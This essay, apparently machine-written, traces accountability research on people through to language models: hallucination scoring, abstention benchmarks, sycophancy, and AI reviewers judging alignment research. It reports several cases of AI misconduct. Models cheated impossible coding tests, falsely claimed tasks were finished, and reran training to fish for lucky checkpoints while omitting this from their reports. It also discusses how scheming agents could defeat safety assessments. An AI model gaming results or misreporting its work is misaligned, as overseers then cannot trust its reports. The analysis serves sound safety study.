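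It matters when people learn that they will have to justify a judgment, because people who have already made up their minds tend to look for reasons they were right. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Tetlock had people read the evidence in a murder case, with the evidence against the defendant coming either first or last. People who did not expect to justify their judgment gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it did not. Those who found out only after reading the evidence did no better than people who never had to justify anything. Telling people early probably changed how they read the evidence.

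Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger found a similar pattern in 1989 when they asked people about controversial political questions. People who knew what their audience thought moved their stated opinions towards the audience's. Those who did not know, and who wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, considered more sides of the question. Those who gave their opinion first and then had to explain it became more rigid and spent their effort defending it. Researchers have looked for a similar attachment to first answers in language models.

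Thinking harder doesn't always help, even under good conditions. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from the number of hours the students studied, and mixed in details that had nothing to do with grades. People who expected to justify their predictions gave these details more weight than others did. They seem to have assumed that being conscientious meant using all the information they were given. A trial judge can exclude irrelevant evidence before a jury hears it, but in most other settings people have to work out for themselves what to ignore.

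Students who expected to explain the Quest case to someone else shifted their ratings of the arguments as much as everyone else did, so having an audience is not enough to keep ratings steady. But these students expected only to pass the arguments on, and had no reason to think anyone would question their own opinion of the case. The experiments do not show whether expecting hard questions about their ratings would have kept those ratings steadier.

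Outside the laboratory, people usually know a lot about their audience. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes a simulated planning meeting with the staff of several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasize the most accurate information, but it could also make them favour information acceptable to the people they felt answerable to. Advertising is perhaps an extreme case, because pleasing the client is part of the job, but a researcher writing for a manager with a known opinion or a journal with a known outlook has the same temptation.

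It may help to ask people to justify how they reached a judgment, rather than reward or punish them only for the result. In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people who expected to explain their procedure made better probability judgments than people who expected to be judged only on accuracy. One explanation is that worrying about the result makes people anxious without helping them see what to do differently. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the experiments in favour of judging people by their process, but notes blind spots in that research. One danger is that people learn to follow the approved procedure and stop asking whether it still works. Results can reveal this if they arrive in time, but when nobody can check the answers, the process may be all that anyone can examine.

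Courts meet several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. A federal trial judge knows before a case begins that the loser may appeal. The three appeal judges will be well informed and entitled to ask for her reasons, and she usually cannot know who they will be. Her audience's views constrain her more when the Supreme Court has just issued an interim order in a similar case.

The written opinion is harder to assess. A judge who has already chosen a winner may write it as a defence of that choice, and the custom of writing as if the law had favoured the winner from the start encourages this. But judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they changed their minds after failing to justify the result they had chosen. These are anecdotes, and nobody knows how often this happens compared with how often a judge makes a weak opinion look strong. A judge is more likely to change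 her mind if she starts writing before she has told anyone how she will rule.

Philosophers have no deadline, but they often work under conditions that make it harder for them than for a judge to stay open to the other side. They publish an answer early in their careers, under their own names, and spend years defending it to colleagues whose views they know. On Lerner and Tetlock's account, these conditions lead people to justify the position they have already taken. A judge who rules on a loan may never have to think about it again, while a philosopher who published a theory of free will thirty years ago is probably still answering objections to it. For philosophers who want to stay open-minded, committing to an answer too soon may be a bigger problem than being asked for one.

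## What happens when language models are made to answer

Academic careers reward philosophers for committing to a position early. Most tests that developers use to compare language models create a similar pressure, because they give no marks for answering "I don't know".

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

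The problem starts when a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has hardly seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the paper's mathematics implies that a model at this stage will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Developers then train the model further, and they could teach it to say when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues think the usual marking scheme discourages this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* for answering and 0 for declining. Answering therefore gives a higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero, even for a blind guess at a birthday, where *p* is 1/365.

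They checked ten influential benchmarks (standard tests for models). Nine gave no credit for declining to answer or saying "I don't know". The tenth gave some credit, but possibly less than for an answer with factual errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, shows how such marking can mislead. Two OpenAI models answered the same 4,326 short factual questions.

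| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put o4-mini first, although it got nearly four times as many questions wrong.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for errors and stating the penalty in the question. The tester chooses a confidence level *t*, and a wrong answer then costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0. The expected score from answering is

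*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Adding *pt* to both sides leaves

***p* > *t*.**

Suppose *t* is 0.75, so that an error loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and a model is 60 per cent confident of its answer. Under the ordinary scheme, the expected score for answering is 0.6, so the model should answer. With the penalty, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80 per cent confidence, the expected score with the penalty is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2, so it should answer. The threshold has the same form as a court's standard of proof.

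The model must be given the penalty for a wrong answer, because no single policy is best for every penalty. At 60 per cent confidence, it should answer if an error loses 1 point and abstain if an error loses 3. Students taking some school and university entrance exams have long been told that they lose marks for wrong answers.

The main experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Under ordinary marking, which has no penalty for errors, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.71 to 0.61 because it removed some right answers along with wrong ones. When the question stated a 1-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other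 three models showed the same pattern. A developer who wants a high leaderboard score therefore has a reason to adopt the safeguard only if the leaderboard penalizes errors.

The models abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four averaged below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Either they overestimated their chances of being right or they failed to apply the rule.

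### How often models abstain

Some questions are unanswerable. A dog owner might say that the vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and ask how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should abstain from answering. Some leave out information or rest on a false assumption, and others concern opinions or things that nobody knows.

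The study tested 20 models. Their success at abstaining ranged from nearly perfect on one set of well-known unknowns to almost complete failure on one set of medical questions with missing details. Larger versions of Meta's Llama model were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. Another language model marked the answers and agreed with human markers 88 per cent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

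Reasoning training made abstention worse. Developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer, often by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and other subjects where a computer can check them. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found an average drop in abstention of 24 per cent. Abstention dropped even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were otherwise stronger. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

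The models often expressed doubts in their working that they left out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem can be solved but fail to say so when it cannot. So at least part of the failure comes from how models handle their doubts.

Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one family of models through its stages of training. Abstention mostly improved at first, then declined after a stage that rewarded only answers a computer could verify as correct. This is better evidence for the argument about incentives than a count of benchmarks, because abstention declined after the kind of training that should reduce it if the argument is right.

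The pattern persists in newer work, at least among fairly small models. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested six model families and found a larger gap between answering well and abstaining well in the reasoning versions than in the ordinary ones. The reasoning models detected that information was missing within at most about the first quarter of their reasoning, but continued anyway. A new training reward that penalised reasoning past that point improved abstention by 14.7 per cent on average and shortened the reasoning by 44 per cent, which shows that reasoning training doesn't have to make abstention worse.

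The models were also worse at abstaining than 83 people who judged a sample of the questions. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because the researchers asked them outright whether each question was answerable but only warned the models that information might be missing.

The company Artificial Analysis tests the factual knowledge of leading commercial models. It takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. In November 2026, the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put this rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its autumn leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, shows 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

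These rates are shares of the questions a model did not get right. A model that got 90 questions in 100 right, 6 wrong and declined 4 would have a rate of 60 per cent. The leaderboard also gives a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 per cent right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22 per cent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11 per cent imply that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. Here is how the two models would compare if the same answers carried different penalties.

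| Model | No penalty | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 44 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is better for someone who can easily check the answers, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better for someone who will act on them without checking. Claude Fable 5.1 might have abstained more if the test had stated a large penalty for wrong answers.

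Guessing has also become less common in some models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate had fallen from 92 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent in GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis has since removed easy questions from the test, so the later figure of 59 per cent does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse. When the test launched in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

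### When abstaining pays too well

The obvious remedy is to reward abstention during training, but a model may then abstain from everything. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* with a small program that had to navigate a maze. The program earned 1 point for reaching the goal, 0.4 for going to a safe square nearby, and nothing for hitting a wall or running out of time. Under two standard training methods, it soon went to the safe square every time. When they used one of these methods with a reward of 0.1 for the safe square, the program almost stopped going there.

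Suppose the program reaches the goal in 20 per cent of its attempts. Trying earns 0.2 points on average and giving up earns 0.4, so it learns to give up. That is sensible for a program that will never improve, but this one could have learned to solve the maze, and once it stops trying it has no further successes to learn from.

Arora and colleagues changed what the training maximises. If *S* is the chance of success, *E* the chance of error and *c* the value placed on abstaining, their method maximises

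(1 − *c*) × log *S* + *c* × log(1 − *E*).

The logarithm of *S* falls without limit as *S* approaches zero, so training still strongly pushes a model that always abstains to try answering. They used the method to train small language models on mathematics. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. Since the model had previously solved at most 20.9 per cent of the problems, the cautious version must have abstained on more than 70 per cent of them.

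One way to test whether a model abstains too often is to make it answer. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2 per cent of the factual questions in the *Nature* paper. When it was told always to guess, its right answers rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent and its wrong answers from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so declining most of those questions was reasonable. If half of the extra answers had been right, the model would have been too cautious for most purposes.

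Kirichenko and colleagues found that when models abstained, they were usually right to. So in 2025, answering when they should have abstained was the more common fault on questions of this kind. But a model can also hedge by setting out the arguments on both sides of a dispute without mentioning that the evidence strongly favours one of them, which a reader could mistake for careful neutrality. A benchmark that sorts questions into answerable and unanswerable can miss this kind of hedging.

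### Making a model take sides

Researchers often study a model's opinions by making it choose from a list of answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues examined this practice using a popular online quiz that asks people whether they agree or disagree with political statements and offers no neutral option. Models gave different answers when the researchers stopped making them pick an option, and also when the researchers reworded the demand to choose.

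Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the quiz. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study with millions of responses, where free-form answers would have taken too much computing. It acknowledges that fixed choices miss much of what a model would say in its own words, but cites evidence that models lean in the same political direction across different questionnaires. This is a fair defence of using the quiz to compare models, but weaker evidence of what a model would say about its views if it could answer freely, since the other questionnaires mostly force a choice too.

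Forced choice causes similar problems with moral questions. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to several language models and to a sample of Americans. Most of the models were biased towards answering "no", so they could advise against an action when asked whether to do it, and in favour of the same action when asked whether to refrain from it. The people did not have this bias. Someone who saw only one version could mistake the model's answer for a moral judgment, when it came partly from the wording.

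The researchers could detect the bias only because the models had to choose. If a model had answered both versions by saying that each side had good reasons, its answers would have looked consistent. A forced answer can therefore be a useful test even when nobody should act on it, provided the tester asks the question in more than one way.

*AbstentionBench*, by contrast, includes moral dilemmas among the questions on which a model should abstain. It also counts a question as unanswerable if it has no documented, commonly agreed answer. By that standard, a model should abstain on whether people have free will, although most of the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey took a side. The standard is less strict than it sounds, because the benchmark's definition of abstention includes answers with caveats. Still, it is disputed whether a model should take a position on a philosophical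 question, and the benchmark labels abstention as correct. *EARS* (2026) makes the related criticism that such benchmarks usually fix in advance what counts as answerable, while in practice this can depend on the system and the request.

### First answers and second thoughts

Like people, models can stick to an answer once they have given it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. A model answered a question and then received advice that supposedly came from another model. The researchers either showed the model its first answer or hid it before the model decided again. This method would be impossible with people, who cannot forget an answer on request, but it works with models because they have no record of an earlier answer unless somebody includes it in the text.

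Models became more confident in their first answer, and changed it less often, when they could see it. The question and the advice were the same whether or not the answer was shown, so the increase in confidence came from seeing their earlier choice. This is cleaner evidence of attachment to an answer than the lawsuit experiments provide for people.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that the same models reacted to contrary advice more strongly than Bayes' rule allows. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident of one of two answers, and an independent adviser is right 70 per cent of the time. If the adviser agrees, the model's confidence should rise to 0.56/0.62, or about 90 per cent. If the adviser disagrees, it should fall to 0.24/0.38, or about 63 per cent. Contrary advice should therefore change the model's confidence more in this case, but the model should still keep its answer.

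In earlier work from 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that chatbots often abandoned correct answers when a user said the answer seemed wrong and asked whether they were sure, without giving a reason. So a model can be too reluctant to change its answer when it rereads it, but too quick to change it when somebody objects. These experiments used older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

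Asking a model whether it is sure is therefore a poor way to check its answer. If the model changes its answer, the objection may have been good, or the model may have changed it only because someone objected. A better check is to give the question and the objection to a copy of the model that has not seen the first answer, and to try a bad objection as well as a good one. If the model accepts both equally often, it is not responding to the quality of the arguments.

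### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions whose answers someone can mark right or wrong. If the question is whether a certain kind of AI system counts as an agent, nobody can apply a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for wrong answers, because nobody can say which answers are wrong. Graders can reward only the answers they agree with or find convincing, and a model that learns from them may become more persuasive without being right more often.

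The argument about incentives still applies. If a grader gives credit for a clear position and none for "it is not clear", a model scores higher by taking a position, however weak the case for it. But the model may answer "it is not clear" to everything if that answer gets too much credit, as in the maze.

A model's record on factual questions is a weaker guide to how well it judges arguments. GPT-5-mini was right to decline most of the factual questions it declined, because it had not learned the answers. On free will, a model has probably read every well-known argument and must judge how much those arguments prove. The models in *AbstentionBench* could do very well on one kind of unanswerable question and very badly on another, so a low guessing rate on facts gives little reason to expect good judgment about arguments.

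Some of the checks work without an answer key. A researcher can reword a philosophical question, or put it to several fresh copies of a model, and see whether the answers agree. No single answer deserves much trust if they disagree, but even answers that agree may share a mistake, because they come from the same training.

Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. A model could give a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that an argument is sound. But testing these probabilities also requires an answer key, to check whether about 70 per cent of the claims rated at 70 per cent are true. Researchers can test a model on forecasts whose outcomes soon become known, but they then have to assume that its probabilities are equally reliable on questions that are never settled.

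## Whether AI systems should give verdicts in conceptual alignment research

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants it to run safety experiments on its own and report the results. First, the company's researchers test the model in 1,000 conversations where it has a reason to lie, such as an instruction to hide a fault in a product. It makes a false statement in three of them. The researchers then show the transcripts to an older AI system they already use as a reviewer and ask whether the result shows that the new model is honest.

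This question has no answer key. It depends partly on what honesty is, since a model can mislead people without saying anything false, and partly on whether a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in deployment. The reviewer could answer yes or no, or it could only list the considerations on each side. Most of the arguments relevant to this choice come from a wider debate about how much alignment research to hand over to AI systems.

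### Why a list of considerations may not be enough

The company has to either give the model the job or hold it back, whatever the reviewer says. If the reviewer calls the question unclear, somebody else will have to answer it, perhaps a manager who has not read the transcripts. If the company releases models unless a reviewer objects, answering "it is not clear" lets the release go ahead, even if nobody intended that, much as Gellius's oath left the money with the defendant.

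A committed answer is also easier to check. Nobody can disprove the reviewer's answer if it says only that the result may show honesty or may just show that the model recognises tests. But if the reviewer writes that the model is honest because it behaved well without being able to tell the test from real work, the researchers can check that reason by asking the model to sort a mixture of test conversations and real ones. If the model sorts nine in ten correctly, the reviewer's reason is wrong, and the researchers have learned that the model can usually tell their test from real work.

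But some verdicts are much easier to check than others. A researcher who commented online on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research pointed out that when an AI system names something missing from an argument, a person can usually confirm it, but confirming that nothing is missing requires searching for gaps all over again. The researchers can therefore examine any flaw the reviewer finds in the honesty test, but they mostly have to trust an approval, which is the verdict the company most wants because it needs one before a release.

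Limited time is another reason to want answers from AI systems. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which companies use AI to build more capable AI and another in which they use AI to make AI safer. He thinks that if the first speeds up greatly while safety work still depends on a small number of human researchers, those researchers will not have enough time. He therefore wants companies to aim for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He expects this to be easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and thinks it could then help people build one.

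This is an argument for doing the work quickly, and it supports verdicts only indirectly. An AI system could save researchers years by finding objections and designing experiments, and still leave the verdict to them. Carlsmith also thinks building the first such system probably won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If he is right, companies can start with experimental work, where people can check the answers, and use it to learn how far to trust AI systems on the rest. But he expects conceptual work to matter later, on the way to superintelligence, and worries that the time for it will be short.

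### What a safety assessment has to get right

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) helps establish whether the next is safe. The plan's final product is an overall safety assessment, which they define as an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The assessment could be a formal argument, a risk report, or one person's judgment. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys the agent, which then helps assess its successor, so one bad assessment can make later ones unreliable.

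The paper's assessment commits to an answer, so the paper does not argue for leaving the question open. It warns that AI research could make the answer look far more certain than it is, even if no AI system involved is trying to deceive anyone.

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can agree on whether its result is correct, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Hardly anyone could define what makes a picture show a bus, but people can tell at a glance whether it does. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones where human judgment is systematically flawed, so people tend to make the same mistakes. Adding reviewers does little to help with these tasks, because reviewers can correct one another only when their mistakes differ.

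Deciding what an honesty test shows is probably a task of this sort. If a company trains its AI systems to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the systems will learn to avoid only the mistakes reviewers notice. Training may even encourage mistakes that reviewers overlook, if those mistakes make the work look better.

AI systems can also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent saves a test under the file name "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. If it happened in the honesty test, the model's three lies in 1,000 conversations would be very weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

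Some earlier models cheated or made false claims when asked for results they could not honestly produce. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29 per cent of samples. Newer models have since replaced both, but a conceptual question that nobody yet knows how to answer is a lot like an impossible coding task, except that a false answer is much harder to expose.

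An agent that admits failure does less harm than one that wrongly claims success. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between a research programme that recognises it has found no way to make the next agent safe and one that wrongly believes it has succeeded. The first can hold the agent back, while the second will release it.

In most sciences, an experiment would eventually reveal the second programme's error, as happened with the physicists who believed in the aether. Researchers cannot safely run the equivalent experiment on a powerful AI system. If the new model lies only when a lie would matter, the company may not learn this until the model has been reporting on safety experiments for months and other decisions depend on its reports.

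Companies learn from releasing weaker models, which often misbehave in ways that are easy to spot and do little damage. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this is mostly the case today. Their argument concerns models that can hide what they are doing or cause a disaster before anyone reacts, and it is stronger if such models arrive suddenly. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the company will get some warning from smaller failures.

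### Ten papers and one assumption

Even if every piece of research is sound, somebody has to combine the pieces. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming is very unlikely. But they may all depend on one assumption, such as that a language model acts out one of the characters it learned to imitate from its training text.

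The paper gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that before anyone reads the papers, the new agent is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that each independent paper doubles the odds that it is safe. Ten independent papers then raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1 per cent chance of danger. If the ten papers repeat the same evidence in different forms, they count as only one, and the odds are 2 to 1. The chance of danger is then about 33 per cent, more than 300 times as high.

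Real cases will mostly fall in between. Suppose a safe agent always passes the test in each paper. If the shared assumption is right, a dangerous agent has an even chance of passing each one, independently of the rest. If the assumption is wrong, even a dangerous agent passes all ten. Let *q* be the probability that the assumption is wrong. The chance that a dangerous agent passes everything is

(1 − *q*) × (1/2)¹⁰ + *q*.

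When *q* is 10 per cent, this is about 0.101. The agent was equally likely to be dangerous or safe at the start, so the chance that it is dangerous after passing all ten tests is 0.101/1.101, or about 9 per cent.

| What the ten papers have in common | Odds of safety | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| An assumption with a 1% chance of being wrong | 91 to 1 | 1.1% |
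| An assumption with a 10% chance of being wrong | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| Everything | 2 to 1 | 33% |

Ninety more papers that rely on the same assumption would barely change the 9 per cent danger, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the assumption is wrong. Research that reduced this possibility from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would cut the danger to about 1 per cent. A company that asked its reviewer for separate verdicts on ten papers could be told, correctly, that each one supports safety, and still not learn that it most needed to investigate the assumption.

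One remedy is to map what each paper depends on. Bowkis and colleagues mention that safety engineers have proposed doing this with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one claim depends on others. But the map can include only the connections that somebody has noticed. Groups of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them seem related, and a new ability can undermine many papers at once. For example, if an agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail.

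A few papers would be easier to combine, but someone would have to choose them well. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to contain the same information. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much information they had preserved. People could then read all the new studies. But if the original papers shared a mistaken assumption, the new studies could repeat it and still reproduce the original conclusions perfectly.

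### AI systems that are bad at philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, worries that AI systems may outperform people at most things but lag behind in philosophy, or do it in a distorted way. He thinks it would then be too late to stop and fix the problem. He considers this worse than bad advice on economic policy, because people can usually recover from a bad policy but might use new technology to lock in mistaken values permanently. He also fears that AI systems will become so persuasive that people cannot defend themselves against bad philosophical arguments. He is uncertain about much of this, but thinks that so much uncertainty leaves plenty of room for things to go wrong.

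Someone who disagreed with Wei Dai replied that people would notice if AI systems were plainly bad at philosophy and wouldn't hand power to them, just as nobody would employ AI systems as mathematicians if they were bad at mathematics. The comparison favours Wei Dai, though. A mathematician can find the line where a false proof breaks down, but a bad argument about free will or honesty may have no line that everyone agrees is wrong. So people would probably notice a system that was hopeless at philosophy, but could easily miss one that was slightly worse than it seemed.

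Wei Dai sees one slim chance of avoiding harm, which is that AI systems might realise for themselves that they are bad at philosophy and understand why this is dangerous. He expects them to lack this insight by default, though he thinks it may be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical ability itself. A company that accepts only a yes or a no from its AI reviewer would remove this chance, because the reviewer could not report that a question was beyond its ability.

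In a later essay, Carlsmith gives a more limited account of where philosophy matters. Philosophers often work out how a familiar concept applies to unfamiliar cases, and AI systems have to do the same in situations unlike those in their training. His main example is manipulation. A system much cleverer than people could influence them in ways they do not understand, so it would have to recognise for itself which of those ways count as manipulation. He calls the skill "human-like philosophy" because some concepts, especially ethical ones, may have no objectively correct application to new cases, and people may just want an AI system to apply them as they themselves would on reflection.

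Carlsmith expects that advanced systems will eventually be able to do this, and thinks getting them to do it is the harder problem. But he doubts that people must settle the great philosophical questions before they build such systems. Many philosophical mistakes do little lasting harm. People don't need subtle philosophy to see that a system should not lie about its motives or copy itself out of a company's control. And a well-behaved system that is unsure how to apply a concept can often ask.

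His account helps divide the question about the honesty test. Whether the new model will make false statements about its experiments is a question of fact, even if nobody can find out in time. Carlsmith suggests that intelligent aliens would probably arrive at similar methods for predicting whether a new technology is safe, because some methods predict better than others. The reviewer can take a position on this question and be right or wrong.

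By contrast, whether the model is dishonest if it leaves out an embarrassing result that nobody asked about may depend partly on what people want from the model. A reviewer that gave a verdict would be making a choice for the company while appearing to report a discovery. The reviewer would do better to explain what depends on the choice and ask the researchers to make it.

### What AI researchers report when they are stuck

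Epoch AI, a research group, has some direct evidence on how current models behave when they have to produce research findings. It tests them on tasks from its own work and marks them by the standard it expects of its employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round with six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work such as data analysis than on tasks that called for judgment. In November, Epoch AI published results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard.

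One mistake in the October round closely resembles the problem of the honesty test. In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return any answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It had drawn a definite conclusion without asking whether its own set-up had caused the result. A reviewer could likewise mistake a flaw in the honesty test for a fact about the new model.

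Epoch AI published another round in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard. In research tasks the models tended to rely on their first attempts and reuse existing ideas, and they preferred their own output to better human work. This looks like the "freezing" that Kruglanski and Webster described in people who want an answer. But the tests don't show that the demand for an answer caused it. The models may have failed to see anything wrong with their first attempts, or their training may have taught them to save effort. To find out, researchers could repeat the tasks but let the models hand in a list of unsolved problems instead.

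The strongest evidence of models covering up a lack of results comes from another Epoch AI test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Neither came close. When they got stuck, both repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Their working shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all.

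Owen and Bye could expose this because the models left a record and a measured score for every run. When a reviewer considers what honesty is, people can read its reasoning, but they have no measured result to check its conclusion against.

AI systems do much better when a benchmark measures their success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, automated researchers worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception. Their best methods reduced these failures more than the methods of 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours each. Starting from human ideas did not improve the automated researchers' results. The gains also carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the automated researchers had not trained on, which makes it less likely that they had only learned to beat one test. Still, a system that excels at raising an honesty score may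 be no better than anyone else at saying what the score means.

Starting afresh may prevent some premature conclusions. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that separate runs of the same research agent often got stuck at quite different scores, and seemed to stay among similar ideas even with much more computing time. Its method periodically splits the agent into several copies that keep the accumulated files but not the conversation, then continues from the copy that scores highest. Over 13 long research and engineering tasks, this improved the average score by 66 per cent compared with a single run using the same amount of computing. A company could likewise give the honesty question to several fresh copies of its reviewer, but it would have no score for choosing which copy to continue from, and picking the most convincing answer would select for persuasiveness.

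### Four rules from the courts

Courts also give verdicts when the evidence is inconclusive, and four of their practices could make an AI system's verdicts safer to use. Two closely resemble ideas in published work on AI safety. The other two are inferences from how courts operate.

A burden of proof is the most familiar of the four. Safety engineers have long put it on whoever claims that a system is safe, who must provide a structured argument with evidence, called a safety case. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms submit safety cases after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, proposes that developers of advanced AI do the same.

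In the example, the team that wants to use the new model would bear the burden of proving that it is honest. The company would also set the standard of proof before the test. If it thinks that trusting a dishonest model with safety research would be 49 times as bad as needlessly holding back an honest one, then by the formula for courts it should require a probability of honesty above 49/50, or 98 per cent. If the reviewer puts that probability at 80 per cent, the team loses and cannot use the model for this research. People can act on that decision, and the reviewer does not have to claim to know whether the model is honest.

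This works only if somebody other than the team applies the standard. A company that tests its own model under commercial pressure has a conflict of interest, much as the Post Office did in the Horizon cases. A burden of proof also favours delay, which does harm if the model would have helped to prevent another disaster. The company can allow for that harm when it sets the standard, but honest people could easily disagree about whether the ratio should be 49 or 5.

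Courts also limit the damage from mistakes by deciding no more than they must, and a reviewer could do this too. Applying the practice to AI reviewers is an inference, though safety cases often do state which uses of a system they cover. Asked whether the new model is honest, the reviewer might answer: "In short conversations like these, the model rarely makes statements it has reason to know are false." It would then list what this leaves open:

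- whether the model can tell that it is being tested
- whether it misleads people by leaving things out
- whether it stays honest in tasks that last for weeks
- whether further training would change any of this.

The narrow answer is much more likely to be true than a plain "yes", and it gives critics a precise claim to dispute. The list also makes it harder for a manager to quote the verdict as proof that the model is honest in general.

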